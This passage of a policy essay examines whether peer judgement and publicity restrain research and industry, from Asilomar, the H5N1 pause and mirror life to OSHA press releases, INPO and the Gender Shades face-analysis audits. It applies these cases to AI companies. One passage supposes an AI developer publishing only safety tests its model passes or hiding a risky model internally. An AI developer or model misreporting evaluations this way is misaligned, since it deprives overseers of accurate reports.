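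In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that the research should go on under strict precautions. The halt that Berg's committee had asked for had lasted about seven months. In some accounts it lasted almost two years, until the NIH issued its official rules in June 1976.

### The bird flu pause

Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) describes a public outcry, with critics warning that an escaped virus could start a deadly pandemic. In January 2012, 40 flu researchers from around the world, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, signed an announcement that they would stop such work for 60 days.

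The signatories wanted time to explain the benefits and safety of the work, and to let governments and funders review their policies, according to Science News' *H5N1 influenza research moratorium ends*. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. When the signatories ended it on 23 January 2013, they wrote that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others", according to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*. They added that nobody should resume the work in a country that had not yet decided on its conditions. The NIH had outlined a framework for assessing such research only the month before. There is no public sign that any of the forty signatories broke the pause.

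The journals also put pressure on the researchers. Grady (2012) reported in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* that *Science* and *Nature* planned to omit details from the two papers. However, both papers later appeared in full.

This episode is weaker evidence that peer judgement influences researchers than the 1974 moratorium is. The public and outside critics had already reacted before the pause, and the two teams had finished the experiments that caused the alarm, so the pause delayed only the follow-up work.

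### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing issued a non-binding statement calling it irresponsible to use the technique on embryos meant for pregnancy until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to protect them from HIV.

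He Jiankui's peers could not have stopped him, because most of them did not know about the experiment. Reuters' *Chinese court sentences 'gene-editing' scientist to three years in prison* cites the state news agency Xinhua as saying that he and his collaborators forged the ethical review papers. When the news came out, scientists called the experiment "monstrous" and a "huge blow" to the reputation of Chinese biomedical research, according to MyJoyOnline's *Chinese scientist who edited genes of twin babies is jailed*, but He Jiankui said he was proud of it.

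The state imposed the heavier penalties. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine without a licence. It also gave two colleagues lesser sentences. MIT Technology Review's *He Jiankui sentenced to three years in prison for CRISPR babies* adds that he received a lifetime ban from reproductive medicine. The condemnation and the sentence may have deterred others, but it is hard to say which mattered more.

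The court also found that the three men had acted "in seeking fame and wealth", according to the translation in European Scientist's *Chinese scientists who gene edited babies jailed for three years*. If the court was right, He Jiankui cared a great deal about his reputation and expected the experiment to improve it. A scientist who thinks he will win fame by being first can treat his colleagues' objections as temporary.

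### The call not to create mirror life

Many of the molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and living things consistently use the same hand for each kind. A mirror organism would be made entirely of the reversed versions. Nobody has made one. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists at a workshop in Virginia picked mirror bacteria as an exciting project for the US National Science Foundation to fund. The foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells.

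In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Ornes (2026) describes how researchers in the field changed their minds. No immunologist or infectious disease specialist had attended the workshop. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to suspect that mirror bacteria could cause infections that nothing in nature would stop. In February 2022 he described his worry to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman raised it with ecologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him. By early 2024 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence, but its members failed to convince themselves it was wrong.

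That December, thirty-eight scientists published their conclusions in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they were safe, and that funders should say they would not pay for such work. They wanted no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, some of which could make longer-lasting drugs. Most of the scientists had begun as sceptics, and some had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of the four principal investigators on the 2019 grant.

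The signatories and their allies have since briefed governments and founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that organises meetings on the risk. Their funders include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which had also paid for Esvelt's early research. Peer judgement was therefore backed by funding for time and staff.

In response, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy announced that they would not support research towards mirror organisms. The main British public funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026). UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms, as The Straits Times reported in *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, but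 no binding worldwide ban exists.

The restraint has held for almost two years. Ireland writes that researchers have scaled back or abandoned the earlier projects, and that the scientists behind the warning believe nobody is now pursuing mirror bacteria. But the usual estimate is that mirror life is still 10 to 30 years away, so nobody has yet been in a position to create it.

Scientists also agree less about the steps they could take now. Adamala would stop at a mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop that machinery because it could produce medicines, and he thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, told Ornes that the danger was about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. The consensus is therefore stronger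 about an organism that nobody can make than about projects that someone would have to give up.

### Why colleagues' opinions carried weight

In all three pauses, the field was small enough for the key researchers to sign. Eleven signatures were enough in 1974 partly because they came from leaders of the field. In 2012, both teams that had altered the virus joined, so neither had to fear that the other would use the pause to get ahead.

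The signatories also depended on the same funders. Academic biologists rely on grants, and other scientists advise on who should get them, so defying the field can hurt a researcher's next application. When the flu pause ended, Collins and Fauci, the heads of the NIH and its infectious disease institute, publicly applauded the researchers for it, and scientists who depend on grants have reason to value such praise.

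Control of publication probably mattered too, because a scientist gains little from a discovery that no journal will print. The evidence for this is weaker, because the two flu papers came out in full and He Jiankui announced the twins' birth without waiting for a journal to publish his work.

Researchers also lost fairly little by waiting. A postponed experiment usually keeps its value for a few months, particularly if competitors have postponed it as well, and none of the pauses took a product off the market. The people who called for the pauses did face some personal consequences. By 1977 Berg was at the centre of a national controversy over recombinant DNA. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, he told a television interviewer that the moratorium had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it again.

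The pauses also count against the prediction that reputational pressure will be weakest when strangers bear the harm. Most victims of an escaped microbe would have had no dealings with the laboratory, yet scientists paused their research to protect them. The scientists also had some personal stake, since laboratory workers would have been among the first infected.

### The objection that money and rules did the work

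Conscience may explain less of Asilomar's success than its admirers think. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that the meeting was "incredibly messy and human", with Nobel laureates on both sides, and that participants started work on guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, notes that companies sent representatives, and researchers already hoped to use engineered bacteria to make insulin. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, the year of the NIH rules. On this view, scientists accepted a short delay because they expected official permission and commercial rewards to follow.

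When the eleven scientists published their letter, no rule prohibited the experiments, and the NIH guidelines came almost two years later. The lawyers' warning came seven months into the halt, so it cannot explain why the halt began.

Biologists could still have anticipated the rules, because Berg and his colleagues had asked the NIH for guidelines in the same letter. Anyone who ignored the letter in 1974 might have needed an NIH grant in 1976. The reply therefore shows that peer judgement can start a pause without legal force, but not that it can sustain one for long. After both earlier pauses, researchers went back to work once they had official conditions or could expect them soon. Supporters of the mirror life warning don't want to rely on peer judgement. Some wrote in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough" and called for lasting policy.

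### Why AI companies are harder to restrain

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. Thousands signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most respected researchers, but the companies carried on. Berg's 1974 letter had far fewer signatures, but its signatories could stop the research by stopping their own work, which mattered more than their number.

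Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes biologists' restraint on mirror life to five conditions: agreement that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial investment, a small research community, no country competing to be first, and pioneers willing to give up their own work. It concludes that AI meets none of them, which is too sweeping about the size of the community. AI research employs a great many people, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so the group of chief executives in charge of them is small.

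The other differences are harder to dismiss. AI developers get much of their money from investors who expect a return, so a scientist's disapproval doesn't threaten their next round of funding the way it might threaten a biologist's grant. Rules on mirror life have a similar gap, because a bar on federal grants doesn't apply to private money. John Glass, one of the 38 signatories, said in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* that he could imagine a future drug company building mirror life and promising to keep it contained.

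An AI company also loses more by waiting than the flu researchers did, because its customers may move to a rival in the meantime. The pauses in AI training in 2026 are a separate case, since they followed security breaches.

An AI company can also keep much of its research from outside scientists simply by not publishing it, whereas He Jiankui had to forge documents to keep his experiment from reviewers. The company doesn't need a journal's approval to release a model either. The heads of a few AI companies could perhaps agree on a pause as quickly as forty flu researchers did, but each would have to trust that the others had stopped. Flu researchers could check this to some extent, because a colleague who broke the pause would eventually have wanted to publish the results.

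## Publicity compared with inspections and fines in other industries

Other industries have far more firms than AI does, so researchers can compare firms that publicity reached with similar firms that it didn't. Their results vary widely. Press releases about dangerous workplaces led neighbouring employers to break far fewer safety rules, but chemical companies that promised to pollute less did no better than companies that made no such promise.

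### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of workplaces a year. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000 ($45,000 in some regions). It did not announce the threshold, so employers could not bargain for a fine just below it.

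Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold as a natural experiment. A site fined $41,000 is probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but it is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. He looked at what inspectors later found at *other* nearby sites in the same sector, where managers and workers had probably seen the story.

Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* compares the effects of fines just above and just below OSHA's threshold for issuing a press release. After a fine just above the threshold, inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per visit at same-sector sites within 5 km than after a fine just below it. However, OSHA applied the threshold loosely, and crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.72 fewer violations per visit for each press release sent, a 73% reduction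 from the average of 2.36 at the comparison sites. Accidents that killed someone or put at least three workers in hospital also became less common nearby, but such accidents are rare and the estimate is imprecise.

Several checks supported the result. Johnson found no effect when he repeated the analysis with invented thresholds, or in regions that had not yet adopted the rule. Sites in other sectors did not improve, no matter how close they were.

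His most quoted figure, that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections, depends heavily on how large an area one counts. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020) explains how he reached it. Within about 50 km of the named site, OSHA carries out some 311 inspections in the same industry over the next three years, and they find 30% fewer violations. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by 48%. Multiplying 311 by 30/48 gives 194, which probably differs from 210 because of rounding. The 2017 draft counted only the 20 or so inspections within 5 km and put the equivalent at "at least 40".

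It also includes only an inspection's effect on the inspected site. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* reports that one extra, randomly assigned OSHA inspection cut serious injury rates at the same company's other sites by 2.2% over four years. Including such effects would lower the 210 figure. In any case, OSHA could not have replaced inspections with press releases, because each release reported what an inspector had found.

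The expected losses seem too small to explain why employers responded so strongly. The average inspection led to a fine of about $4,600, so a workplace with a 1% chance of inspection each year faced an expected annual fine of $46. Only about 1% of inspections led to a fine large enough to trigger a press release, so a typical workplace had roughly a one in 10,000 chance of being named each year. Even if being named cost $1 million, that would add only $100 a year to the expected loss. Dangerous workplaces were more likely to be named, and managers who had just read about a neighbour may have overestimated their own risk. Workers could also use that story against their own employer without waiting for OSHA to name it.

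Johnson's evidence suggests that employers improved because of pressure from workers. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), employers improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Johnson also found no sign that managers were simply learning which rules OSHA meant to enforce, because they improved at least as much on rules the press release had not mentioned. Customers sometimes reacted too. Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. The school also reports that company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

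Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy began, doubts that press releases can achieve so much. He told Safety+Health that they might have a short-term effect but that he did not see a long-term one. Johnson's draft provides some evidence against this, since the effect persisted for the three years he could follow. Foulke's stronger objection is that an employer with a hundred minor violations and a small fine never appeared in a press release, although it might have had the bigger safety problem. The first Trump administration discontinued the policy.

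The people at risk in this study were workers, whom employers need. The result is therefore consistent with the research on fraud and pollution, in which companies lost reputation mainly by harming people they dealt with. But publicity was not enough unless the workers had the power to act on it.

### Toxic emissions and the reported number

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, is a closer test of third-party harm because many of the people at risk were neighbours of the factories rather than customers. The law requires factories above a certain size to report how much of each listed chemical they release, but it did not require them to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures.

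The EPA published the first figures in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day, a small sum for a large manufacturer. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies with the largest share-price falls later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Reported releases nationwide fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. Polluters seemed to have cut their emissions because investors had punished them.

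Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, questioned both parts of this account. Every company's figures came out on the same day. If oil shares happened to fall that day for some other reason, a test that treats each company as separate evidence would wrongly count each company's loss as investors punishing it for its figures. When Bui corrected for this, the share-price effect for oil companies was no longer statistically significant.

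She then examined individual refineries. They had become much cleaner, but their toxic emissions fell as they spent more on controlling other air pollutants, which the law did limit. Refineries also had lower toxic emissions in states with their own reduction targets. Bui concluded that publicity had probably worked mainly by giving state and local officials the information they needed to regulate. Her results show how easily people can credit publicity with reductions that regulation caused, though she studied only one industry and investors may have responded to the figures in others.

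Mark Cohen, who wrote the 1997 study with Shameek Konar, reviewed the field in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001). He was confident that the inventory had made firms cut emissions, but he thought nobody fully understood how, so one could not assume that another disclosure programme would succeed. He also pointed out that disclosure, unlike a legal cap on pollution, does not guarantee any particular reduction.

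It was also unclear whether the reported reductions were real. Companies supplied the figures themselves, and the EPA checked only small samples of about 50 plants. Even an honest company could improve its position on the list without polluting less. Cohen described how a firm near the top could turn a subsidiary into an outside supplier, so that the subsidiary's emissions appeared under another name. A company might also delay cutting a large release of one chemical to remove a small amount of another that alarmed the public more. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found a related pattern among firms subject to mandatory disclosure. Compared with smaller firms, large firms reduced their total emissions but did not significantly reduce their most harmful emissions.

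### Responsible Care

The chemical industry responded to bad publicity with its own programme, Responsible Care. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the main American trade association made Responsible Care a condition of membership.

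*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which had ten principles and six codes with more than a hundred management practices. The codes specified what activities companies should carry out but not how much pollution to cut, so a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. The industry association had never expelled a company for falling short, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It relied on meetings where companies that lagged behind might feel embarrassed in front of their peers.

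King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies and found, in one analysis, that members reduced their pollution more slowly. When they compared plants before and after their owners joined, they found no statistically significant effect. However, few plants changed status and the data on output were poor, so this comparison could have missed a modest effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, repeated the exercise with 2,735 plants belonging to 1,523 firms between 1988 and 2001. Their main difficulty was that companies choose whether to join. Firms that expect trouble with pollution may join to get help or to deflect criticism, and firms that were about to clean up anyway may join to get credit for it. To get around this, they looked at pressures on a company's other plants. For example, a strict regulator in New Jersey might make Dow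 more willing to join, but it wouldn't directly make Dow's plant in Louisiana cleaner.

On average, membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, was 7% to 9% higher than that of comparable non-members. The unfavourable result depends on the statistical correction, because in the uncorrected figures members' pollution intensity fell by 11.8% a year, compared with 2.6% for everyone else. The finding that membership brought no detectable improvement is safer than the claim that it increased pollution, since it appeared across many versions of the analysis.

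The industry told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. This suggests that the industry had accepted part of the criticism, though it doesn't show that the earlier programme worked.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

American nuclear operators built a stricter system. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the country's utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees, who studies regulation, described it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The system works as follows:

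1. Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch people work and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which go beyond the government's.
2. The team presents its findings to the plant's managers and to the utility's chief executive, who must say how the company will fix the problems. INPO also grades the plant, with 1 as the best grade.
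3. At a private annual meeting, INPO's president shows the grades to the assembled chief executives, with each utility's name beside its result.
4. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs money as well as pride.
5. If a utility still doesn't improve, INPO can go over the chief executive's head to the board, or turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close the plant.

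The chief executives take part because an accident at one plant harms every operator. After Three Mile Island, the commission imposed expensive new requirements on the whole industry, including plants that had run well. Few members of the public could tell a good operator from a bad one. American law also makes reactor owners contribute to a shared compensation fund if an accident costs more than the responsible plant's own insurance covers. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out more generally that the costs of such failures often fall on a whole industry.

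Peer pressure was not always enough. Rees describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose managers INPO had criticised for years with little result. In March 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept in the control room. INPO then pressed the company's directors to change its leadership, and senior executives left. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice passed its assessments to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The threat of passing on assessments is credible partly because INPO has seldom needed to carry it out.

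Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer after 1980, but it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. Every utility joined, so there is no comparison group, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same years. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note this problem with self-regulation in concentrated industries generally. The case for INPO rests on Rees's close account of how it changed managers' behaviour, which is weaker evidence than Johnson's natural experiment.

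INPO also differs from ordinary publicity because the public never sees the grades. A chief executive can admit a failing to his peers without the press reporting it. Most utilities at the time were local monopolies, so an engineer who helped another company's plant was not helping a competitor.

### Boycotts and cage-free eggs

Campaigners usually have no inspectors or regulator to call on, so they threaten a company's reputation directly. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King examined boycotts that national newspapers covered between 1990 and 2005 and that targeted listed American companies. Roughly a quarter to a third of the targets made some concession. Companies were more likely to concede when the press paid a lot of attention and when their reputation or sales were already declining. The sample leaves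 out boycotts that no national newspaper covered, so the success rate for all boycotts is probably lower.

Many companies responded instead by publicizing their good works, such as charitable gifts or environmental projects. In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013), Mary-Hunter McDonnell and King counted these announcements by the targets of 221 boycotts from the same years. The companies made significantly more of them after a boycott began, especially when it attracted more coverage or when they had a better reputation to protect. The good works could be real without addressing the practice that the boycotters objected to. For example, a company boycotted over conditions in a supplier's factory could donate to a school.

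The campaigns against battery cages are a harder test of publicity, because hens can't put pressure on a company by taking their business elsewhere or quitting. Groups such as The Humane League and Mercy For Animals usually began by privately asking a food company to stop buying eggs from caged hens. If it refused, they used petitions, protests and advertisements that attacked its brand. Between 2015 and 2018 they won pledges from almost all the largest food retailers, fast-food chains and catering companies in America and Europe.

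Most of the companies with the earliest deadlines kept their promises to go cage-free. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, which funded many of the campaigns, reported in 2023 that almost 1,000 companies had done so, or 88% of those that had promised to be cage-free by the end of 2022. He has an interest in the campaigns' success, and the rate is based on the number of companies rather than eggs, so a small restaurant chain counts as much as a large supermarket company. Some of the largest American buyers had set deadlines of 2025 and then fell behind. Kroger, a supermarket company, replaced its promise of 100% by 2025 with a goal of about 70% by 2030. Still, clever reporting could not have produced the rise in the share of American laying hens that live outside cages, from about one in ten in the mid-2010s to about four in ten by 2024.

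Laws caused part of the shift to cage-free eggs. California and several other states banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, which forced farmers to build cage-free barns regardless of what food companies had promised. But many of the pledges came before these bans took effect, and they covered states and countries without one. The campaigns are therefore evidence against the prediction that companies will ignore harm to outsiders. Organised campaigners acted on the hens' behalf and made the companies' customers and executives uncomfortable.

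Meeting the demand was also cheap. A food company could work out in advance what cage-free eggs would cost, and eggs were usually one ingredient among many. A moderate campaign could therefore satisfy the condition p × L > C. Delaying an AI model could cost far more if a rival went ahead, but that rivalry may also raise L. If a few months' lead is worth billions, a campaign that drives away a few key engineers does more damage than it would at a company with time to replace them.

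### When publicity can replace enforcement

Inspections mainly raise p, the probability that the facts are discovered, and publicity mainly raises L, the company's loss if they are. Because the two are multiplied together, raising one achieves little when the other is close to zero.

Publicity can therefore come closest to replacing enforcement when outsiders can easily check the facts without an inspector, as when a company publicly sells a product or signs a contract. A company either meets or breaks a demand to buy no eggs from caged hens. An AI company's promise to take care when it trains a model is much closer to the Responsible Care codes. Outsiders would need access to the company's records to check whether it had kept that promise, and someone would need the power to demand that access. AI safety statutes have begun to grant some of that power.

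When a company chooses and measures the figure it reports, publicity may improve only that figure. An AI developer could publish only the results of safety tests its model passes. It could also keep its riskiest model for internal use and so out of reports on released products, much as a chemical company could move a polluting subsidiary off its books. An independent tester who picks the tests and covers internal models would make both harder.

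INPO's approach seems to suit AI in some ways, because the industry has few leading companies and one developer's disaster would probably bring new rules for all of them. But AI developers compete for the same customers, and inspectors from a rival could carry away valuable secrets. Chemical companies had a similar worry about far less intrusive disclosure. One company official told Cohen that he had tried to work out his own firm's production process from published emissions and permits, and had come within a few percentage points.

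## Face-analysis companies after a public audit

In 2018 two researchers published the error rates of face-analysis products from three named companies. A follow-up study retested those products and added two products from companies the first study had not named, which gave it a small comparison group. Such groups are rare in research on AI companies.

Face-analysis software estimates traits such as gender and age from a photograph. Face recognition, which police use to look for suspects, matches a face to a particular person. The same companies often sell both.

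### The Gender Shades audit

As a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, Joy Buolamwini built an art installation that people controlled by moving their heads. Its commercial head-tracking software was so unreliable on darker skin that a lighter-skinned colleague had to demonstrate the installation, according to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Buolamwini, who is black, then tried photographs of herself in other programs. Several did not detect a face, and the rest got her gender wrong.

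*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) used new photographs because about 80% of the people in one standard test set and 86% in another had lighter skin. The researchers collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which all have many women in parliament. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale. Of the people in the new set, 46% had darker skin, defined as the three darkest types, and 45% were women.

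They ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which labelled each face male or female. Microsoft and IBM had large shares of the market, and including Face++ let them check whether software developed in Asia made different mistakes. Overall, the products mislabelled between 6% and 12% of the faces. For darker-skinned women the error rate was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM, while for lighter-skinned men it was at most 0.8%. Publishing only overall accuracy would have hidden this difference.

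The researchers borrowed their disclosure method from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually warn the manufacturer before publishing it. In December 2017 they sent all three companies a version of the paper that did not name them. On 9 February 2018 the *New York Times* reported the results under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", and the public version of the paper named the companies. A video and a website explained the findings to people who would not read a conference paper. Because the audit named several competitors, each also had to worry that the others would fix the problem first.

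### What the named companies fixed

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) tested the products on the same portraits in August 2018. All three named companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Days from notice to new version | Gap in May 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
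|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 66 | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 189 | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | Yes | 190 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | – | Not tested | 31.37 |
| Kairos | No | – | Not tested | 22.50 |

In 2017 Microsoft's product mislabelled 20.8% of the darker-skinned women in the test set, or roughly 56 of about 270, and none of the lighter-skinned men. By August 2018 its error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.52%, or about four women, and the gap between the two groups had shrunk by 19.28 points, or 93%.

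Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women was 31.37%, and the rate for Kairos, a small face-recognition company in Miami, was 22.50%. Neither company's system made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

### How much of this the audit caused

This is among the strongest evidence that publicity has changed an AI product. Outsiders tested the old and new versions on the same photographs, which they had not given to any company between the tests. The new versions came out within about six months of the notice. Amazon's error rate in 2018 was also close to those of IBM and Face++ before the audit, and Kairos's was close to Microsoft's. FedScoop described Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, as "a kind of control group".

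Amazon and Kairos make a weak control group. Nobody had tested them on these portraits in 2017, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose them for particular reasons. Police were using Amazon's software, and Kairos's founder had already responded publicly to the first audit, so Kairos had felt some of the pressure without being named. There were also only five companies, so misjudging one could change the conclusion.

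The audit's effect is most doubtful in IBM's case. In a reply reproduced on MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* web page, IBM wrote that it had been working on its new version for nine months, so it started well before it saw the results. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, said the new model "isn't specifically a response to her paper". His account is plausible, because the model had a different design and half a million new training images, which would have been a lot to put together in 66 days. The audit may only have hurried the release or led IBM to check its work against Buolamwini's test.

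Without IBM, the remaining evidence is from Microsoft and Face++. Microsoft announced its update in June 2018 as a response to "recent concerns" and directed readers to Gender Shades. It had collected new training data focused on skin tone, gender and age, with help from its own fairness researchers. Gebru had joined Microsoft's research division by the time the paper came out. It is therefore hard to tell how much of Microsoft's response came from bad press and how much from colleagues who understood the problem and wanted to solve it.

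The companies may also have fixed the fault simply because somebody had found it. Their overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so customers got a better product. In terms of p × L > C, the cost of changing was small and may even have been negative, which makes this an easy test for reputational pressure. Still, Microsoft and IBM had sold these products without noticing the gap or without thinking it urgent, and the audit at least made the gap harder to ignore.

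### Friendly and hostile replies

The companies' public statements after the audit were a poor guide to what they would do. IBM thanked Buolamwini for her "important contribution" and sent its own test results. Microsoft called fairness a critical issue and promised further investment. Face++ had not replied by 6 February 2018, yet it later cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by 30.4 percentage points, the most of the three. IBM improved the least, although it had sent the warmest reply.

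IBM's own figures also understated its errors. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on a copy of the test that it built, whereas Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence, which left out many hard cases.

Amazon disputed the follow-up the day after it came out in January 2019. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, a manager at Amazon's cloud business, called it "misleading". He objected that the researchers had tested a version of Rekognition, Amazon's software for analysing and recognising faces, from before Amazon's November improvements. He also objected that they had not reported a confidence threshold, although Amazon told police to rely only on matches with at least 99% confidence. His third objection was that they had tested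 face analysis, which uses different technology from the face recognition that worried the public. He wrote that Amazon's own test on 12,000 images had found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

Wood's point about the technology is fair, since a product can be good at guessing gender and bad at matching faces, or the reverse. His other objections are weaker. An update in November does not change what customers were using in August, and IBM's figures show how a high threshold can hide failures. Outsiders could not check Amazon's 12,000 images. His complaint that the researchers had ignored Amazon's offers to collaborate, even if true, has no bearing on the error rates.

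### The tasks nobody had audited

Amazon improved on the previously audited task. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company no earlier audit had covered. It used photographs of 80 celebrities to test five tasks: guessing gender, guessing age, naming the celebrity, spotting a smile and finding the face. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-served groups in October 2019.

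| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Name | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Amazon's gap on gender was 31.37 points in August 2018, before the follow-up named it, and half a point about nine months after. The celebrity photographs in the later test may have been easier than the earlier portraits, and Amazon dated part of its improvement to the November before it was named. Even so, the only one of the three companies that had never faced an audit still had a large gap on gender.

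The age results help rule out the possibility that Microsoft and Amazon simply made better software than Clarifai or cared more about fairness in general. In either case, they should have had smaller gaps on age too, but their gaps were more than twice as large as Clarifai's. Raji and colleagues concluded that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks they have publicly failed. The age comparison is less reliable than the gender one because the celebrities in the four groups differed in age. The lighter-skinned women averaged 32 and the darker-skinned men 41, so some of the gap may reflect differences in how accurately the software guesses different ages.

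Two years later, the improvement in gender accuracy had lasted. Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021), in *Two-Face*, ran the same celebrity photographs through the products again and found that accuracy had fallen by less than one point on gender, but by 17 points at Amazon and 21 at Microsoft on age. They suggest that improving one task may have damaged another, but they could not inspect the software to check. They may also have scored age more strictly. Raji and colleagues had allowed an "8-year acceptance margin", while Jaiswal and colleagues counted a guess as right only if it was within four years of the true age.

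The improvement also depended on the kind of photograph. On 7,000 ordinary pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, Microsoft's gap in gender classification was 20.2 points, this time to the disadvantage of black men. Its software found no face in 18% of the pictures, and these failures seem to account for most of its errors. Gender Shades had left undetected faces out of its calculations, so a company trying only to improve its Gender Shades score had no reason to detect more faces.

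An audit that reports one number can put strong pressure on a company to improve that number but little pressure to improve anything else. The polluters in the Toxics Release Inventory had a similar incentive. Organisations that publish scorecards of AI developers will have the same problem if companies know in advance which questions count. Changing the questions each year would help, but it would make progress harder to track.

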